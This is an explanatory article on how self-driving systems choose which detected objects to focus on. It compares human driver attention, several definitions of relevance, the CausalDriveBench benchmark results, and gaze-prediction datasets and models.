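# How self-driving systems choose which objects to focus on and how they rate risk

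## Why does a self-driving system select objects, and how do human drivers do it?

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle in place of a human driver. On a city street, its sensors may detect dozens of road users at once, plus signs, traffic lights and parked vehicles. Most of these don't affect what the vehicle should do in the next few seconds. Object selection means choosing which detected objects later reasoning or planning will consider. Some systems explicitly imitate human drivers by picking a few objects, recording attributes of each (appearance, position, motion and how dangerous it is) and planning from that short description.

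The *ego vehicle* is the vehicle that the system controls. A *relevant object* is one that affects, or could soon affect, how the ego vehicle should drive, though researchers disagree about which objects qualify. A *critical object* is one that a system has selected as relevant, though the selection may be wrong.

For example, the ego vehicle might be travelling along an ordinary street at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) under a green light. A car 30 m ahead in the same lane is moving at 10 m/s. A pedestrian 28 m ahead is 2 m from the ego vehicle's path, which is 2 m wide, and is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. A van is parked off the path, and an oncoming car is keeping to its own lane. A good detector would return all five objects, including the traffic light. Selection means deciding which of the five the system should analyse further.

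### From sensing to control

Traditional driving software works in steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) gather raw data. Detection identifies objects in the data, for example by drawing a box around each car. Tracking links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that each car keeps the same identity and the software can estimate its speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Newer systems merge several or all of these steps into one neural network.

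A self-driving system can select objects at several stages of processing. In *Agent Prioritization for Autonomous Navigation*, Refaat, Ding and colleagues (2019) described a system from the self-driving company Waymo that does so straight after detection. A ranking module gives every road user an importance score based on how much it matters to the ego vehicle. The highest-ranked road users go to computationally intensive models for tracking, prediction and the recognition of gestures or indicator lights. The rest go through models that need less computation and may be less accurate, but they still reach the planner. This is a soft priority, whereas a hard filter would remove the low-ranked road users from later processing altogether.

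Selection can also come before detection. The scheme in *Adaptive Optimization of Autonomous Vehicle Computational Resources for Performance and Energy Improvement* (2021) gives each of four cameras an importance factor between 0 and 1, based on how far away the nearest activity is. If the vehicle is turning, the camera on the side of the turn gets a 1 whatever the distance. Selection can happen inside a neural network too, without a list of objects. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), Xia and colleagues used predicted maps of drivers' gaze to give some parts of the image more weight than others.

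Because selection comes after detection, a system can miss an object either by failing to detect it or by detecting it and then not selecting it. These two failures need different fixes.

### Reasons to select

The most obvious reason for a self-driving system to select objects is to save time. Refaat and colleagues pointed to a prediction algorithm that needed 0.5 to 1.2 seconds for scenes with only ten people in them, and to a tracker that took 6 to 10 milliseconds per frame. Running that tracker for fifty objects one after another would take 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, in which a car at 14 m/s covers 4 to 7 metres. Ranking is much faster. The Waymo model sorted thousands of road users in about half a millisecond, although it relied on a neural network that took about 10 milliseconds. The engineers ran that network in parallel and used its output from the previous planning cycle, with almost no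 loss of quality.

Those timings are from 2019 or earlier, and processors have improved since. The argument is also weaker for a network that processes the whole scene in one pass, because the computation it needs depends much less on how many road users are present. It is somewhat stronger for systems that describe objects in words, because each extra object means more text to generate before the car can act.

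Selection also simplifies planning. In the Waymo planner, each road user imposes a constraint, and the software adjusts the trajectory until it satisfies them all. Removing a constraint that the trajectory already meets with room to spare usually doesn't change the result, so a correct selection does no harm. An incorrect selection may remove a constraint that should have changed the trajectory. Selection also reduces the number of possible interactions to consider, since forty road users form 780 pairs that might influence one another, while five form ten.

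Selecting objects also makes a system's behavior easier to explain. A person can check a list of three objects against a video and see that the system overlooked the pedestrian, but checking a network's response to everything in view is much harder. In *FSDAM*, Hamid, Cui and colleagues (2025) used 90 annotated examples to train a model that predicts where a driver is looking and writes one sentence each on the scene, the current focus of attention, the likely next focus and the reason for the shift. These sentences are easy to read, but they may not match what a car acts on.

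### How drivers divide their attention

Human drivers have to select what to look at because they see only a small area sharply. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) explain in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* that vision is sharpest in the fovea, a central patch of the visual field about 2 degrees across. At the pedestrian's distance of 28 m, that patch covers roughly one metre of street. The periphery, outside the central 5 degrees, makes up more than 95% of the visual field. Drivers therefore sample the scene by moving their eyes, which psychologists call overt attention. They can also shift attention without moving their eyes, which is called covert attention and does not show up in eye-tracking recordings.

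Two kinds of attention guide where a driver looks next. Bottom-up attention responds to how a thing looks, such as a flashing light or a bright jacket that stands out from its background. Top-down attention follows the driver's goal and knowledge. *DiffAttn* (2026), which presents a model for predicting drivers' gaze, describes the two as competing continuously.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos find considerable evidence that the top-down influence is large. Drivers check the speedometer more often when experimenters make holding a speed more important than following a vehicle. Their side-to-side search is about as wide at night as by day, even though darkness should weaken bottom-up cues. They miss changes to trees and buildings more often than changes to vehicles and signs. Appearance still carries information, partly because people design signs, traffic lights and brake lights to stand out. In one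 line of experiments, participants could judge whether to stop or go when they saw only the conspicuous regions of a scene, and also when those regions were masked. Researchers do not yet know how the brain combines the two influences.

Peripheral vision is blurry, but drivers use it to stay in lane, monitor their surroundings and choose where to look next, according to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks* (Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz, 2022), a review of 60 papers, 36 of them on driving. Peripheral vision is better for locating things than for identifying them. Drivers in a simulator could notice from the corner of an eye that a sign had changed, but had to look directly at it to tell what it had changed to. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that experienced drivers can steer by peripheral vision alone, but then react slowly when the vehicle ahead brakes.

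Drivers also watch for hazards that have not appeared yet. The simulator study *Knowing me, knowing you* used a zebra crossing, a bus stop and a playground as cues that point to a hazard before any pedestrian appears. Psychologists test this skill by cutting a road video to black and asking the viewer what the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. *Effects of Hazard Types on Hazard Perception and Decision-Making Among Adolescent Bicyclists* reports that the test separates experienced drivers from inexperienced ones. *HazAPP*, the protocol for a trial of parents' driving instruction, attributes over 45% of novice drivers' crashes to a failure to anticipate and respond to a hazard.

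Selective attention supports what the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley called situation awareness. Endsley's 1995 account has three levels: perceiving what is in a situation, understanding what it means for the task, and projecting what will happen next. In the street scene, a driver sees the pedestrian, understands that this person is heading for the road, and expects a step into the lane. The second and third levels depend on the first, so a driver who doesn't perceive the pedestrian cannot anticipate that step.

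### Looked but failed to see

Drivers can look at something without perceiving it. Researchers call these "looked but failed to see" errors, and in the typical case a driver at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle and pulls out in front of it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute many of these errors to shallow processing while the driver's attention is elsewhere. They add that a motorcycle is small and blends into a background of signposts, trees and road markings. Drivers who also ride motorcycles make fewer of these errors, so knowing what to look for seems to help.

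People can miss hazards even when they are looking for them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which participants saw road images for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether the road was safe. One in ten did not report a child running towards the road, and more than half did not report an adult or child standing close beside it.

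Some of these errors may be failures of memory. *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments in a simulator built around a full-size car. Drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions, often after looking directly at it, and even when they were pulling out into a dangerous gap. In the first experiment the unreported vehicles were 14 motorcycles, four cars and two large goods vehicles. Forgetting was more common when drivers made more head movements between looking at the motorcycle and taking the memory test, but how long they had looked at it did not predict forgetting. The volunteers in the first experiment were mostly young, and those who took the memory tests knew that tests were coming, so the rates may not carry over to real roads. The distinction between forgetting an object and never registering it is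 still useful to engineers, because software that keeps every tracked object in memory can prevent only the forgetting.

Crash records cannot separate drivers who never looked from drivers who looked but failed to see. British police assigned "ineffective observation" to 64% of the other vehicles in fatal or serious collisions with pedal cycles between 2020 and 2024, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025). The label covers both kinds of driver, and it reflects an officer's quick opinion at the time of the collision.

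### What engineers copy

Engineers copy the results of human attention more than the process behind it. Many models learn to predict a gaze map, an image-sized map showing where drivers looked. *SalM²* (2025) combines top-down information about the meaning of the scene with bottom-up information from the image. *DiffAttn* adds a layer from a large language model that supplies some of the top-down knowledge. Hamid and colleagues go further and imitate anticipation with a model that identifies the next thing a driver will check. Waymo's division between compute-heavy and lightweight processing also resembles the division between foveal and peripheral vision, though the resemblance may not be intentional.

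Self-driving systems lack the bottleneck that makes human drivers select what to look at, because a car's cameras can cover every direction at once and have no fovea to move. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* points out that most neural driving models give all of that input equal weight. Models trained on gaze recordings also mostly miss covert attention and peripheral monitoring, which the recordings do not capture. If a driver looks at the car ahead while also monitoring a pedestrian, the gaze map shows only the car, and a model trained on it would learn to favour the car. Years of driving experience are also hard to copy. The model from Hamid and colleagues has to predict the next focus from a single image, without the driver's memory of the last few seconds.

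Human attention can suggest ways for a self-driving system to select objects, but it is a rather doubtful standard for judging the system's choices. A machine has different limits from a human driver, and it should not copy human failures such as overlooking motorcycles.

### Counting hits and misses

A more direct test compares the selected objects with the relevant ones. Suppose a system detects ten objects, four of them relevant, and selects five, including three of the relevant ones. Recall is the share of relevant objects that the system selected, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is the share of selected objects that were relevant, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Both numbers are needed to judge the selection, because selecting all ten objects would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 40%.

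Both also depend on the cutoff score the system uses to select objects. Average precision (AP) avoids this by scoring the whole ranking. Suppose the four relevant objects rank 1st, 2nd, 5th and 8th by importance score. Precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2, 3/5 and 4/8, which averages 0.775, or 77.5%. A ranking with all four relevant objects at the top would score 100%. Benchmarks differ somewhat in the exact formula.

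These numbers can overstate how well a system performs. If the street held a fifth relevant object that the detector missed, recall over all relevant objects would be 3 out of 5, or 60%, but a test that counts only detected objects would still give 75%. AP also gives all relevant objects equal weight, so a system that ranks a traffic cone first and a child eighth gets the same score as one that ranks the child first and the cone eighth, provided both count as relevant.

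## Which objects count as relevant to driving?

Measuring recall and precision requires a list of relevant objects, and researchers draw up that list in different ways. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, compare several earlier definitions. In some, an object is relevant if missing it could endanger the ego vehicle or cause a collision. In others, it is relevant if it affects a human driver's decisions, or if it makes a human driver stop or change lane. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez prefer to measure how much the object affects the automated vehicle's own driving. HOIST, a set of simulated scenes with human labels, uses a wider definition that includes anything the ego vehicle should consider to drive safely.

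Many dataset builders have defined relevance with a cutoff. Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) point out in *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* that the KITTI driving dataset scores only objects taller than a certain height in the image, and that nuScenes, a dataset of city driving in Boston and Singapore, sets a maximum distance for each type of object. Nobody derived these cutoffs from an argument about safety.

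### Four definitions and what they are for

The simplest definition counts an object as relevant if a driver looks at it. This suits research on human attention, and gaze recordings are fairly easy to collect. But the recordings miss what drivers see in their peripheral vision, and Mori and colleagues add that there is no obvious way to extend a gaze-based definition to objects that are hidden or outside the driver's field of view.

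Under a second definition, an object is relevant if it changes how the ego vehicle drives now. This definition helps engineers explain a manoeuvre or save computation. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) measures this relevance with the open-source driving system Autoware, which plans five seconds of driving on an empty road and then plans again with one object added. The object's relevance is the average distance between the two trajectories. A car turning across the ego vehicle's path at a junction scored 6.1 m because it forced the ego vehicle to slow down.

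Even under this definition, which objects count as relevant depends on the threshold. Lusvarghi and colleagues label an object relevant if its effect is above zero. *Attention Is Not Relevance* uses a different planner and requires an object to change the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 m, because reordering that planner's inputs could alone cause changes almost that large. A car ahead whose only effect is to slow the ego vehicle by 1 m/s would be relevant under the first threshold but not the second.

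The third definition adds whatever could soon affect how the car drives, so that the system can anticipate it. The fourth counts whatever could cause a collision if the system missed it, and engineers use this definition to decide what a perception system must detect. Mori and colleagues count an object as relevant if it could change the self-driving car's set of safe trajectories, and they assume the worst about anything uncertain. For a car ahead, they assume that the self-driving car accelerates at 10 m/s² during a reaction time of 1.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s².

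With those values, the ego vehicle in the street scene from section 1 covers 32 m while it reacts, reaches 29 m/s and needs another 60 m to stop. The car ahead stops in 5 m, so it is relevant at any gap below about 87 m, ignoring the length of the cars. The actual gap is 30 m. The oncoming car is relevant from more than 250 m away, since in the worst case it accelerates towards the ego vehicle until the ego vehicle has stopped. The parked van is relevant within about 90 m, because the method uses no lane information and can't rule out that the road leads towards it.

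| Object | A driver looks at it | It changes the plan now | It could change the plan soon | Missing it could cause a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian | Perhaps only in peripheral vision | Yes, if the planner predicts the crossing | Yes | Yes |
| Oncoming car | Perhaps | No | No, if it shows no sign of leaving its lane | Yes |
| Parked van | Perhaps | No | No | Yes |
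| Green light | Probably | Depends on the planner | Yes, if it turns red | Not covered |

The car ahead changes the ego vehicle's plan because, at constant speeds, the gap between them would shrink from 30 m to 10 m over 5 s. The ego vehicle is also on course to hit the pedestrian, who would be 0.8 m inside its path when it arrives in 2 s.

The definitions disagree most about road users who are supposed to give way. Lusvarghi and colleagues tested a car that stops at a junction to give way. The car did not change the planned trajectory and scored zero for relevance, although human annotators in an earlier dataset had labelled the same kind of car as relevant. Lusvarghi and colleagues conclude that their measure is more accurate than the annotators. That is true if the aim is to explain what the planner did. However, they gave the planner the other car's true movements for the next ten seconds,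 taken from the simulation, including its stop. A real vehicle doesn't have this information and has to keep tracking the other car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) accordingly requires a perception system to detect vehicles that must stop at a red light.

Storms, Mori and Peters (2023) extended the worst-case definition to city streets in *SURE-Val*. When they applied it to nuScenes, it removed only 10% of the objects in a region reaching 80 m ahead and 50 m to each side. To check that these objects were irrelevant, they ran a network that predicts human driving, with and without the removed objects in its input, and the pattern of errors stayed the same. When they deleted the vehicles within 2 m of the ego vehicle's line of travel, which made up only 5% of the objects, the errors changed detectably. The check compares errors over the whole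 dataset, so it could overlook a rare but dangerous omission.

A list this long is useful for testing detectors, where an unnecessary entry does little harm, but much less useful for choosing the few objects a planner should account for.

### Active, dormant and distractor objects

On the same nuScenes recordings, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, judged that most visible objects are irrelevant at any given moment. Their benchmark tests whether driving models can tell which objects matter, and it sorts objects into three classes:

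active(X) ⇔ S(G) ≠ S(G − X)

dormant(X) ⇔ not active(X), and some state in R(X) would make X active

distractor(X) ⇔ neither active(X) nor dormant(X)

Here S is the ego vehicle's state (its speed, acceleration and change of heading). G is the actual scene, and G − X is the same scene with object X absent for the past 2 seconds. R(X) is the set of states that X could reach in one physically feasible transition within 0.5 seconds. An active object already affects how the ego vehicle drives, a dormant object could do so after one such transition, and a distractor is visible but has no plausible way to influence the ego vehicle.

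The 2-second window includes objects that have already affected the ego vehicle. A green light that the vehicle has just passed is still active, because without it the vehicle would not have entered the junction. A parked truck is active if the driver is keeping slightly to one side to clear it, even if the steering wheel is straight. An object's class also depends on the route. A vehicle to the left may be dormant when the ego vehicle is going straight, but active when the ego vehicle is moving into the left lane.

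In the street scene, the green light is active because it permits the ego vehicle to proceed. The car ahead is active if the ego vehicle has begun to slow for it and dormant otherwise. The pedestrian is probably dormant. The van and the oncoming car are distractors.

An object is "active" if it influenced the driver, whether or not it should have. If the driver overlooked a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian would not change the driving, so the pedestrian isn't active. No one can rerun a recorded drive with an object missing, so every label is a judgement about what the driver would have done.

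Removing one object at a time also has a logical flaw, which Lusvarghi and colleagues illustrate with a car waiting to turn left while two others approach. If either approaching car vanished, the ego vehicle would still have to wait for the other, so neither counts as relevant. When two objects would each constrain the ego vehicle independently, Chembu and colleagues depart from their own formula and keep both as active. Lusvarghi and colleagues instead add each object separately to an empty road, but this misses objects that matter only in combination. If a van blocks the lane, for example, an oncoming car determines whether the ego vehicle can pull out around it, yet the same car on an otherwise empty road changes nothing. Storms and colleagues worked out equations for this case but left it out of their nuScenes test, partly because the recordings don't show whether the driver intends to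 pass.

### What the half-second limit leaves out

Chembu and colleagues need a time limit because almost any pedestrian or vehicle could matter eventually. But their limit of half a second is short compared with the time a car needs to respond. A car travelling at 14 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² takes 2 s and 14 m to stop, not counting reaction time.

The half-second limit is also unclear for the pedestrian in the street scene, who will walk 0.7 m in that time and still be 1.3 m from the ego vehicle's path. If a dormant object has to be able to enter the path within the limit, this pedestrian is a distractor, even though the pedestrian and the vehicle are on course to collide. If it only has to reach a state that a careful driver would respond to, the pedestrian is dormant. Chembu and colleagues seem to intend the looser reading, since they count a pedestrian at the kerb who faces the road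 and is moving forward as dormant. On that reading, however, the classification depends more on the annotator's idea of a careful driver than on the half-second limit.

Chembu and colleagues also restrict the dormant class to road users who visibly intend to move towards the ego vehicle's path. This excludes a person standing still near a crossing and facing away, anyone behind a fence, and a parked car whose door might open. They accept a small loss of coverage to keep the class manageable, but the loss may matter more on the road than in a benchmark, because a child standing at the kerb can start running without warning.

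### Building the benchmark

Chembu and colleagues took about four moments from each of 850 nuScenes scenes and discarded moments that had no suitable road users or in which the driving was unexplained, which left 3,189. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 used camera images, maps and motion data to draft a graph for each moment, showing the objects and their effects on the ego vehicle. People reviewed every graph and edited 46% of them. Of those edits, 90% changed an object's causal status, most often by relabeling a cause as a distractor. The model evidently labeled too many objects as causes, though Chembu and colleagues note that their prompts may have been partly responsible.

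The 7,285 questions were generated from a varied subset of 815 moments. Of these questions, 83% have yes-or-no answers and the rest are multiple choice. An independent check of 365 questions found three errors. The class labels are less certain. Two annotators who separately labelled 50 moments agreed well on active objects and distractors, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) at 0.87 and 0.91, but less well on dormant objects, at 0.63.

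Before the human review, software automatically marked every road user behind the ego vehicle as a distractor, which affected 1,483 scenes. This rule is open to question because vehicles behind rarely cause what a driver does, but they affect what the driver can safely do next. Mori and colleagues treat a vehicle following closely as relevant because the ego vehicle must not brake needlessly in front of it. The software's rule would also mark an ambulance approaching from behind as a distractor unless a reviewer changed the label back.

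### How 13 models scored

Chembu and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and produce a driving trajectory, and three general-purpose vision-language models (VLMs), which are designed to produce only text. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four VLAs scored below chance. Their low scores may partly reflect formatting, since answers that the scoring software couldn't read counted as wrong. Most of the models have around 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest models now available.

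| Model | Active | Dormant | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (VLM) | 68.7% | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (VLM) | 56.7% | 64.1% | 73.5% |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B (VLA) | 69.1% | 63.9% | 71.7% |
| RecogDrive (VLA) | 69.9% | 48.6% | 45.9% |
| Orion (VLA) | 30.3% | 53.3% | 78.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B (VLA) | 46.4% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| Mean of all 13 | 55.7% | 48.5% | 52.0% |

Dormant objects have the lowest average score, but the three columns mix question types differently, so small gaps between them are not very informative. Scores for individual question types are more useful. Object selection depends on distinguishing dormant objects from active ones and on rejecting conspicuous objects that did not cause the ego vehicle's behavior. The models scored lowest on these two skills, averaging 35.5% and 40.7% respectively.

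The VLAs scored an average of 6.8 percentage points higher on active objects than on distractors, while the general-purpose models scored an average of 6.5 points lower. Chembu and colleagues infer that training on driving teaches models to treat conspicuous objects as relevant even when they aren't. Orion, a VLA, did better on distractors than on active objects, but this may be because it tends to answer "no", which is correct for many distractor questions.

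Models that answered the questions better did not tend to predict driving better. UniDrive-VLA predicted the recorded trajectories best, with an average error of 0.68 m, but came seventh on the questions. Cosmos-Reason-2 came first on the questions and fifth on trajectories. The correlation between the two was between about −0.1 and 0 across all 13 models, but with so few models, there could still be a moderate relationship in either direction.

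A further test used 1,000 reference trajectories for altered scenes, such as one in which a pedestrian steps onto a crossing. Most models either kept roughly their original trajectory or changed it far too much. WiseAD adapted best, making a suitable change in 49% of cases, although it had answered only 39% of the questions correctly. A language model helped to produce the reference trajectories, so each is one reasonable response to the change rather than a record of what a driver did.

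### Traffic lights, closed lanes and hidden areas

All these definitions work best for moving objects that the car could hit. Mori and colleagues wrote their equations for two bodies that might collide, and they acknowledge that traffic signs would need different requirements. Missing a red light, for example, is dangerous because of the cross traffic rather than the light itself.

Removing a traffic light is ambiguous because it could leave a junction without lights, which calls for caution, or an open road, which does not. For a planner that drives on by default, adding a green light to an empty road changes nothing, so the light would score zero. Changing the light from green to red is a better test, and CausalDriveBench includes such questions. However, its rules allow only road users to be classed as dormant or distractors. A green light that is about to change therefore has no class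 unless it is already active, and neither does a signal meant for the neighbouring lane. The benchmark has no distractor questions to test whether a model mistakes the neighbouring lane's signal for its own.

A test that removes one object at a time doesn't work for lane closures made up of many objects. If twenty cones close a lane, removing one leaves it closed, so the test would classify every cone as irrelevant. The system has to treat the row of cones as one object.

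Objects in hidden areas may not be detected, so they can't be classified. CausalDriveBench includes only what at least one camera can see, so a child behind the parked van doesn't appear in the graph, and the van itself is labeled a distractor. A human driver might slow down because of what the van could be hiding. Lusvarghi and colleagues partly address this problem by including vehicles that the ego vehicle's sensors could not detect in their simulated training data. They also use their model to map where a vehicle would be relevant if one were there, and a perception system could use these maps to decide where to look. So far they have done this for a single T-junction with no pedestrians.

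## Can a system learn what to focus on from where drivers look?

A system can choose which objects to focus on by assuming that the relevant ones are those a driver would look at. A network trained on eye-tracking recordings predicts where a driver would look in a new scene, and software selects the objects there. Networks now predict gaze fairly well, but it is less certain that this helps a car drive.

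### Recording where drivers look

To record where drivers look in a car, researchers give them eye-tracking glasses that also film the road. Software matches that film to the picture from a fixed camera on the car and works out which point in the picture the driver was looking at. DR(eye)VE, an early dataset that researchers still use, contains about six hours of driving by eight people.

The software that matches a driver's gaze to the camera's picture sometimes puts it in the wrong place. *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023) shows cases from the DR(eye)VE dataset in which the driver looked down and the software placed the gaze on the car's bonnet. It also placed glances at the mirror on whatever was behind the mirror, and when drivers looked beyond the edge of the picture during a turn, it placed their gaze somewhere inside the picture.

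Dangerous moments are also rare on ordinary drives. For *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017), Xia, Zhang and colleagues therefore selected videos of braking events and tracked the eyes of people watching them in a laboratory. Their dataset, BDD-A, has 1,426 clips of about ten seconds each. According to *CoCAtt* (2021), the viewers had to imagine that they were driving, and the same method was later used for DADA-2000, a set of 2,000 accident videos.

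People look at a driving video differently from how they look at the road when they drive. When researchers showed DR(eye)VE videos to people in a laboratory, many viewers did not check the intersecting road before the car yielded, because only a small part of that road was visible on the monitor. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024) reports that their gaze stayed closer to the centre as a result, and suggests that BDD-A has the same problem.

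A driving simulator avoids some of these problems. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 people drive with a steering wheel and pedals while a virtual-reality headset tracked their eyes. The participants controlled the car themselves and all faced the same hazards. The recordings came to 1.2 million frames.

### From eye positions to a gaze map

The eyes pause on one spot (a fixation) and then jump to another. To make a gaze map, software places a smooth round blob on each recorded gaze point and adds the blobs together. Zhuang and colleagues combined the points from ten consecutive frames and used blobs with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. Dividing the map by its total makes the values add up to 1, so each value is the share of looking that fell on that spot.

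A network learns to predict these maps from road images. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its map and the recorded one, and the usual measure of that difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(G‖P) = Σ G(i) × ln(G(i) / P(i))

Here G is the recorded map, P is the predicted map, and the sum runs over every position i in the image. The result is 0 if the maps are identical and grows as they diverge.

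Suppose an image has only three areas, and drivers spent 70% of their looking time on the car ahead, 20% on a pedestrian and 10% elsewhere. If a network predicts 80%, 10% and 10%, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.05. If it predicts 89%, 1% and 10%, the divergence rises to 0.43. A prediction of 50%, 20% and 30% shifts about as much weight but leaves the pedestrian's share at 20%, and the divergence is only 0.13. The measure penalises a network heavily for giving almost no weight to a place where drivers looked. It doesn't consider what they were looking at, so a billboard that drew 20% of their looking time would count as much as the pedestrian.

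### From a gaze map to a list of objects

To select objects, the system has to combine the map with the output of a detector. *Where and What* (Rong, Kassautzki and colleagues, 2022) gave each object the highest map value inside its box and selected it if that value passed a threshold. A system could instead use the mean value inside the object's box or outline. If a driver watches only the front of a long lorry, the lorry gets a high maximum but a low mean. However, a blob that spills over from a neighbouring object distorts the maximum more easily than the mean.

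The detector found an average of 10.5 objects in each BDD-A test image, of which 4.2 counted as looked at. With a threshold of 0.3, Rong and colleagues achieved 83% recall and 64% precision. Raising it to 0.7 cut recall to 62% and increased precision to 80%. These figures measure agreement with the viewers' gaze, so leaving out an object that mattered but drew no gaze counts as correct.

The same experiment included a baseline that ignored the image and always used the average gaze map from the training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.9%, compared with 72.8% for the model from Rong and colleagues and 73.8% for the best network tested. Most of the networks' success on this test could therefore come from the fact that people usually look straight ahead. The model from Rong and colleagues scored 81.7% in the central area but only 34.8% outside it, where a pedestrian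 about to step off the pavement often is.

### Adding what drivers look at, and why

A gaze map doesn't identify the objects in it. *Where, What, Why* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced W3DA, a dataset that adds to each map a short description of what the driver was looking at and a sentence explaining why. It has 69,980 images from DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, DADA-2000 and a fourth gaze dataset, LBW. Software chose moments when the scene or the gaze had changed noticeably, because a driver following another car may look at the same place for minutes. A vision-language model then drafted the descriptions from the image, the gaze map and facts such as the weather, and human experts corrected them.

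A model and an expert supplied the "why" sentences afterwards, without asking the drivers why they had looked. A system trained on these sentences therefore learns to give reasons that sound plausible to other people.

Zhou and colleagues used W3DA to train LLada, which produces the map and the text together. A language model processes the image and the context, and the internal state of one special token guides a decoder that draws the map. LLada had a much lower KL divergence than earlier networks, but its correlation with recorded gaze was only slightly higher. An older network, MLNet, did better on a third measure, the overlap between the predicted and recorded maps.

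Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scene to Object*, argue that a labelling model given the photograph and the gaze map together often describes conspicuous things that nobody looked at. For their version of the dataset, G-W3DA, they instructed the model to find the bright spots on the gaze map first, then identify what the photograph showed there. A segmentation model traced each object's outline, and software calculated the mean gaze value inside it. The software kept objects with a mean above 0.2. If none passed, it kept the object with the highest mean, unless that mean was zero, in which case it rejected the object as invented.

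G-W3DA covers 61,656 images and averages 1.86 attended objects per image, with 2.55 in accident videos and about 1.1 in ordinary driving. Mean gaze inside the outlines is 0.30, up from 0.18 with the original descriptions, but some of the increase is automatic because the software used the same measure to choose the outlines.

Ke and colleagues trained DualGaze-VLM on this data to predict a map for either a single named object or the whole scene. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) have since reported better whole-scene scores in *FocusDrive*. In the table, the first number is KL divergence (lower is better) and the second is correlation with recorded gaze (1 is perfect).

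| Model | Normal driving | Critical situations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERFNet (images only) | 1.98 / 0.56 | 1.59 / 0.54 | 2.18 / 0.39 |
| LLada | 1.22 / 0.58 | 1.23 / 0.58 | 1.93 / 0.40 |
| FSDAM | 1.41 / 0.58 | 1.22 / 0.59 | 1.84 / 0.44 |
| DualGaze-VLM | 1.23 / 0.61 | 1.11 / 0.62 | 1.70 / 0.47 |
| FocusDrive | 1.14 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.67 | 1.56 / 0.52 |

All five models do worst on accidents, where a good prediction would be most useful. Ke and colleagues blame this partly on the videos, which have watermarks, lens distortion and unusual camera heights. FSDAM, which Hamid and colleagues trained on only 90 annotated examples, beats LLada on accidents, so adding more gaze data may not be the best way to improve these models.

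### People and models before an accident

Accident videos can also be used to test whether looking in the right places goes with understanding the danger. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) built a benchmark called Attention-DADA from 50 accident videos and 50 accident-free ones in DADA-2000. They cut each video into five overlapping two-second clips, covering the period from 6.5 to 0.5 seconds before the collision or, in accident-free videos, before the end. Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, and after each clip they judged whether an accident was about to happen. Five vision-language models did the same task.

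In the earliest clips, people had an F1 score of 0.46, below Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.54) and o4-mini (0.55). In the clips that began 3.5 seconds before the event, people scored 0.73 and both models scored 0.56. In the last clips, people scored 0.88 and both models scored 0.62. People's gaze patterns changed as an accident approached but stayed stable in the accident-free videos. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

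Ryu and Wallraven then tried to improve the models' performance by emphasising the parts of the video that people had looked at. Performance rose by around 4% for the open models and by less than 1% for the commercial ones. Adding a written instruction, such as to pay special attention to the vehicle, helped more, with gains of about 7% and 6.5% respectively.

They also compared how people and models ranked seven kinds of area, such as vehicles, people and road surface. If human-like attention made predictions accurate, the rankings should agree more closely on videos that a model judged well. That happened in only one of six comparisons, which involved ordinary driving with written instructions, and in none of the accident comparisons. However, the models' rankings rely on imprecise estimates of which pixels influenced the output.

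The human recordings also give a rough idea of how well a gaze model could do. Gaze maps from different people watching the same accident clips had an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.75, while FocusDrive reached 0.52 on accidents in W3DA. The clips and methods differ, but the models probably still have room to improve.

### Filtering the input by human attention

Researchers at the University of Limerick made more forceful use of gaze in visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about an image. In *Optimizing Visual Question Answering Models for Driving* (2024), they compared the objects that people and a model called LXMERT attended to when answering questions about driving. They found differences and added a filter that favours relevant objects.

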